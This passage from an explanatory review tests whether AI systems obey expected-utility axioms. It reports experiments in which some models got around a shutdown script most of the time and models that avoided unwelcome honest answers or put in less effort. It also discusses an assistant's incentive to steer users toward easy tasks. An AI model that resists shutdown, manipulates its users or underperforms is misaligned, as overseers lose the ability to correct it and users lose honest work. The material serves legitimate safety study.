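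Whether this drawback is acceptable depends partly on how often machines resist shutdown. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested.

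These results suggest that the models were mostly trying to finish their assigned task. They are weaker evidence about newer models, or about a system that has its own reasons to keep running. Thorstad adds that no model in the experiment could have done serious harm by carrying on.

#### Other ways to depart from the axioms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend Thornley's idea from shutdown to any change of task. If an assistant can earn 10 points for an easy request and 3 for a hard one, and wants the highest total over time, it has a reason to persuade its user to make easy requests. To avoid this, they propose an assistant with complete preferences within each fixed schedule of tasks, but gaps in its preferences between different schedules. It would try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it received.

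*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as part of a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences. Each action specifies whether the robot shuts down, and the human's message includes whether they want it to. The design requires, among other things, that preferences about ordinary actions and preferences about shutdown not depend on each other. "Non-Archimedean" utilities let one consideration outweigh any amount of another, which violates the continuity axiom. With such utilities, a robot could rank obeying a shutdown command above any number of deliveries.

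Barrington proposes a similar priority for absolute duties, such as not killing or not interfering with a shutdown button. The agent first compares how badly each action is expected to violate its duties, rounded so that very small risks count as zero. It uses ordinary expected value only to break ties.

The rounding leads to choices that violate independence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing will kill Amber but save many other people; otherwise it will only frighten her. A 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, so Ronnie should fire for the chance of saving the others. But if he knew the chamber was loaded, his duty would forbid it, and if he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. He should refrain whichever he learned, even though he should fire if he learns nothing.

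An agent like Ronnie might pay a penny to avoid finding out whether the chamber is loaded, which is the kind of loss that Gustafsson's money pump for independence produces. Barrington replies that such pumps measure losses only by outcomes, while this agent also cares about its duties. The reply does not fully meet the objection, since Ronnie could have had the same plan without paying the penny.

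Barrington's reply about training is stronger. Developers could penalise a medical system whenever it prescribes a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the drug works. They could also train one module to maximise reward and another to veto its unacceptable actions. In either case, breaking a duty for a better outcome would not earn the system more reward, so this training would give it no reason to abandon its duties and become an ordinary maximiser.

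## 2025–2026: Tests of language models against the axioms

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between two options thousands of times at little cost. Since 2025, several groups have done this to check how closely models' choices fit the axioms. Their tests have covered rankings, gambles, prices, bets and effort, and a model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### A ranking of 500 outcomes

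For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders to estimate the probability that a model picks one outcome over the other.

They then fitted a *random-utility model*, in which an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with variance σ²:

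$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and rises towards 1. If a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, and both variances are 0.25, the model picks the parrot 92% of the time. The 500 outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs, so two numbers per outcome can predict the choices well only if those choices are fairly consistent. The fit improved as models got larger. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if answers were random, which is strong evidence of transitivity among these outcomes.

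In the lottery test, too, larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. This held both when the probabilities were stated and when the model had to estimate them, such as each candidate's chance of winning an election. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have this property by construction. The match is informative here because these utilities come from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, which does not guarantee that they predict how it ranks lotteries. But a model could have a small average error and still make Allais's choices, so a direct test of independence would need matched pairs of lotteries like his.

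Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value situations as means to an end. Each of 20 scenarios had two starting points and two possible results. One starting point might have a 70% chance of leading to the good result and the other a 20% chance. Larger models' utilities for the starting points came closer to what those chances implied, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities instead.

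When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The ranking therefore helps predict answers outside the A-or-B format, though it fails to predict many of them.

The fitted utilities can also conflict with a model's answers about its own values. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but its answer to a direct question may be that it doesn't value one country's people above another's.

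### What forced choice leaves out

These experiments provide little evidence about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues mention preferential gaps, but they measure completeness by how consistently a model picks the same option across different framings of a question. They call this measure decisiveness and describe it as a proxy.

A model with a gap in its preferences must still answer "A" or "B". If it answers at random, the researchers record 50%, the same as for indifference. They also record 50% if it always picks the option listed first, because they swap the order. If it follows an arbitrary habit, such as picking the shorter description, they record a firm preference.

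The random-utility model can also hide a gap. Suppose a language model is choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album from the start of the report. It picks the egg plus a dollar over the plain egg 95% of the time, the plain egg over the album 50% of the time, and the egg plus a dollar over the album only 59% of the time. This looks like a gap, but the formula reproduces all three percentages if the egg's utility has a variance of 1 with or without the dollar, the dollar adds 2.33 to its average utility, and the album's utility has the same average as the plain egg's but a variance of 100.

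A better test would improve each option in turn:

| Comparison | Indifferent between egg and album | Gap between egg and album |
|---|---|---|
| Egg plus a dollar, or egg | Picks the dollar | Picks the dollar |
| Album plus a dollar, or album | Picks the dollar | Picks the dollar |
| Egg plus a dollar, or album | Picks the dollar | No settled choice |
| Album plus a dollar, or egg | Picks the dollar | No settled choice |

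A large variance for the album can no longer explain the results in the last column, because it would also make the choice between the two versions of the album nearly random. The dollar could prevent that only by adding a great deal of utility, and then the improved album would beat the egg. This assumes that the dollar doesn't change an option's variance and that the random variations are independent.

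They might not be independent, because how much a model values anything to do with albums could drift between conversations, which would produce the same pattern without any gap. Letting the model answer "no preference" would help, since a model with a gap should keep giving that answer after the improvement. But developers also train models to avoid taking sides, so researchers would need to check the answer against what the model does when it has to act.

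### Choosing a task and then doing it

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models do the tasks they chose, rather than only state preferences between hypothetical outcomes. In the largest experiment, each model chose and answered one question from each of 900 pairs. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers wrote the rest to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything.

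Nearly every model preferred this last group to the others, and all 20 tended to avoid ethical judgements and product recommendations. The gap between a model's most and least favoured categories was typically wide enough for it to choose the favourite 97% of the time. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker.

In another experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work with a similar amount of output. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers trained for this, since customers want AI to do tedious work. Here too, training by reward may have produced a preference that nobody specified.

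These choices affect what the model does next, so they are better evidence than choices between imaginary outcomes. But the outcome of each option is certain, so the choices don't test how a model would weigh a favoured task against a risk.

### Small improvements and new comparisons

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the claim that large models have coherent values. They point out that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and test whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A ladder might run from a species surviving only in zoos to the same species thriving in the wild. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and another language model.

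The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed outcomes, repeating each comparison 20 times. If a model prefers each version to the one below it on the ladder, moving up the ladder should never make it less likely to choose the version over a given fixed outcome. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the series of seven win rates met this condition. Yet when the models chose between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

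This shows a real inconsistency, but the 59.5% figure exaggerates its size. A series fails if it contains even one small drop. Each series has six steps, so if drops were independent, a drop in about 8% of steps would be enough to produce that figure. A drop also creates a cycle only if it changes which option the model usually picks, so the result is compatible with a cycle rate below 1% on the original outcomes.

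The test can also be too lenient, because a completely flat series passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%. But its win rates barely rose along the ladders, and it had the smallest share of series with a statistically reliable trend, so part of its score may come from not responding to the improvements.

A preferential gap would produce a flat series of win rates around 50%. Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were mostly near 0 or 1, but they ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model always give its most probable answer. A 51% lean then produces the same win rate as a firm preference.

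When models answered without reasoning, they passed about 40% of the series about religion and personal freedom and 68% of those about life and species. Random mistakes would probably not produce such a difference. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which are sharper about religion than about whether a species should survive.

### The four axioms, one at a time

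Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (*Sparks of Rationality*, 2026) wrote questions to test each of the four VNM axioms. They found violations in every model family they tested, but fewer when a model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

They then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When offered a sure sum or a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average winnings exceeded the sure sum. The axioms don't require this. An agent whose utility is the square root of its winnings obeys all four axioms, but prefers a certain $5 (utility 2.24) to a 10% chance of $100 (expected utility 1), even though the gamble pays $10 on average. Qwen3-4B may have treated the question as an arithmetic problem with a right answer.

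The model's attitude to risk was also easy to change. After a prompt that described mild fear, it never gambled. A utility function estimated under one prompt may therefore fail to predict the same model's choices under another.

Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. This preference, called *ambiguity aversion*, can conflict with Savage's theory. If a robot would rather bet on a fair coin than on the stairs being wet, and also rather than on the stairs being dry, then its probabilities for wet and dry must both be below one half, which is impossible because they must sum to one.

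Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve of their models disliked risk. This only appears to contradict the result for Qwen3-4B, because their models had to answer at once, without reasoning. They chose between investment portfolios with a stated average return μ and standard deviation σ, and the researchers fitted

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

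A higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3, a wide enough gap to change which portfolio a model should choose. For example, one portfolio might have a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another 14% and 35%. They score 6.6 and 9.6 under the estimate for Qwen3-8B, so it should take the riskier one. Ministral 3 should take the safer one, because under its estimate the scores are 2.7 and −2.2.

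The twelve models always ranked a portfolio above one with a lower return and higher risk, and their choices were transitive in 86% to 100% of the relevant triples. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one label. Adding a clearly worse third portfolio also changed the relative odds of choosing each of the first two, which economists call a failure of the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The VNM theorem assumes that an agent's ranking of two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available, though its independence axiom is a separate condition about mixing lotteries.

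Buchanan and Foster also report "completeness" scores, but these measure how often a model gives a valid label, not whether it has preferential gaps. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because about a quarter of its probability went to other words.

Continuity is difficult to test for another reason. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions rule nothing out when the set of options is finite. A robot that refuses a 1% chance of a fall, then a 0.1% chance, then a 0.01% chance might still accept a smaller one. Any practical test has to check something weaker, such as whether preferences change gradually.

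The remaining requirements can be tested exactly on finite data. Suppose a model buys 4 apples and 1 orange when apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and 1 apple and 4 oranges when the prices are reversed. It spends $9 each time, but each time the other basket would have cost only $6. No utility function that always values more fruit explains both purchases. Economists score such data by the fraction to which they must shrink the budgets to remove the contradiction, here 6/9, or 0.67. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in a 2023 study, better than people in comparable experiments. That study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which makes contradictions harder to find. Later work found that giving a model an expert persona substantially reduced its consistency.

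Another approach assumes a utility function from the start. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines fifteen tests from economics and fits one utility function to all the answers, allowing for errors and random replies. This gives an estimate of what a model values. But this kind of method returns a utility function even for a model that violates the axioms, so we also need to know how well the function fits.

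### Prices that don't add up

A model can rank options consistently but be inconsistent about how strongly it prefers one to another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used prices to test whether preference strengths were consistent. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels: the most the person would pay for one item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

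Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $500 for a direct flight and $400 for one with a stop, and the tickets cost $360 and $220. The traveller would gain $140 from the direct flight and $180 from the other, so the direct flight's price would have to fall by $40 for the two to be equally good. If the model instead answers that the price could rise by $20 before the two were equally good, its answers imply different choices of ticket.

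Depending on the model, the two methods gave reliably different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons and opposite purchase recommendations in 2% to 12.5%. Even the best single set of dollar values left a typical error of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, failed the overall test on all nine sets of questions. Qwen 3.6 27B failed on only four, but it had the largest errors for hotels, so it probably passed the others because its answers varied too much for the test to detect a contradiction.

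These models were judging what somebody else would want, so the results don't directly concern their own preferences. Ford and colleagues also assume that each dollar is worth the same to the person, which the VNM axioms don't require. Still, an assistant that acts for people has to make judgements like these, and no single utility function could reproduce the ones these models made.

### Bets against a model's forecasts

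An expected-utility maximiser also needs consistent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a bettor could win for certain by trading at a model's stated probabilities. They gave 15 models a share's recent returns and asked about each of 14 events for the next trading day in a separate conversation.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a share's price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise". The first two add up to 0.7833. At prices matching these probabilities, a bettor who buys a third of a $1 ticket on each separate event and sells a third of a ticket on the combination makes about 1.1 cents whatever the share does.

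Every model allowed some guaranteed profit, averaging from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to almost 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody placed these bets, so the figures measure inconsistency, not money lost.

Andrews and Sarkar studied gpt-oss-120b most closely. Little of its inconsistency came from randomness, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Irrelevant remarks made the inconsistency worse, and some raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Even mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% increased the profit. But the inconsistency almost disappeared when they put all 14 events in one question.

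This model can produce consistent probabilities when it receives the related questions together. An AI agent that keeps its earlier estimates in its context during a long task might be much harder to exploit than many separate copies answering one question each. A company that runs thousands of copies at once would remain exploitable unless the copies shared their estimates.

### Working for a preferred outcome

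If a model's ranking of outcomes describes its goals, the ranking should affect what the model does to bring those outcomes about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the ranking experiment with seven models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from fitting.

They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked high and one with an outcome it ranked low. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promises.

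| What the researchers compared | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal to do well, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome. A direct appeal produced a reliable improvement in 25 of them.

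A maximiser that has a reason to limit its effort should work harder for outcomes it ranks higher. Without such a reason, it should do its best even for a low-ranked outcome. In three of the four subject areas, for example, the outcomes were lives saved, and saving a lower-ranked group is still better than saving nobody. But the models evidently weren't doing their best. In the test of direct appeals, both prompts promised to fund care at a children's hospital, and the appeal still improved the work.

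The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional. The drop in quality for harmful causes suggests that they responded to the promised outcomes, but they may instead have learned to do poor work whenever a request mentions something harmful, without comparing outcomes.

Zhou and Ackerman's result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that models steadily favour some tasks. A model can have a stable tendency to pick one question over another without working harder to bring about a distant event that it ranks highly. The forecasts about power and survival depend on models making that extra effort, which a well-fitting utility function did not predict for these seven models.

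### Whether coherence grows with capability

Mazeika and colleagues found that almost every measure of coherence improved with capability. In Wang and colleagues' question experiment, more capable models likewise had lower rates of cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of this trend reflects weaker models' bias towards whichever option comes first. When models with a strong bias of this kind were excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for questions. For work tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues reply that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. This is fair, since a trader could exploit the bias by choosing the order of the offers. But the bias suggests that part of the improvement comes from reading the question properly rather than from more settled preferences.

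Pass rates on the ladder test do not rise steadily with model size. Among three sizes of GPT-5.4 without reasoning, the smallest passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. The much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed 60%. Reasoning made more difference than size. It raised the pass rates of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

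In the betting test, models with more consistent probabilities tended to forecast more accurately (rank correlation 0.91). But gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, was the most consistent, ahead of much newer and more capable models such as Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

One trend in the 2025 study points the other way. The larger the model, the more closely its choices between $1,000 now and more money later fitted a *hyperbolic* discount curve, which also describes many people's choices. Suppose a model divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 in a month, because the later payment is worth only about $955 to it. But it prefers $1,050 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, because it values them at about $457 and $455 respectively. If it still measures delay from the present after 12 months, it will reverse its choice.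 It can therefore satisfy the VNM axioms at each moment and still pay a penny to switch to the later payment and another to switch back.

The studies support a limited version of the claim. Strong models show fewer preference cycles than weak ones. On harder tests, recent models differ widely in ways that size and general ability don't explain, and reasoning before answering usually helps. The studies don't show that losses from bad trades, the cause proposed in the coherence argument, produced the improvement, because nobody selected these models for surviving such trades.

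### Training towards the axioms

Developers could also make models more coherent on purpose. Andrews proposes penalties that are zero exactly when a model's answers fit some set of probabilities, some utility function, or both. The guaranteed betting profit is one such penalty, and the budget test supplies another. Developers could generate the questions automatically, without knowing the right answers. Andrews reports no experiment and stresses that a model incurring no penalty could still have terrible goals.

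Buchanan and Foster have shown that training can also determine part of the utility function. They trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β, one nearly risk-neutral and one clearly risk-averse, and its later choices closely matched both targets.

If developers adopt such methods, future models may resemble expected-utility maximisers because companies want predictable products, whether or not money pumps would have had that effect. The same methods could work against Thornley's shutdown proposal, because penalising choices that no single utility function explains would train away the preferential gap between short and long runs, unless developers exempted choices about shutdown.
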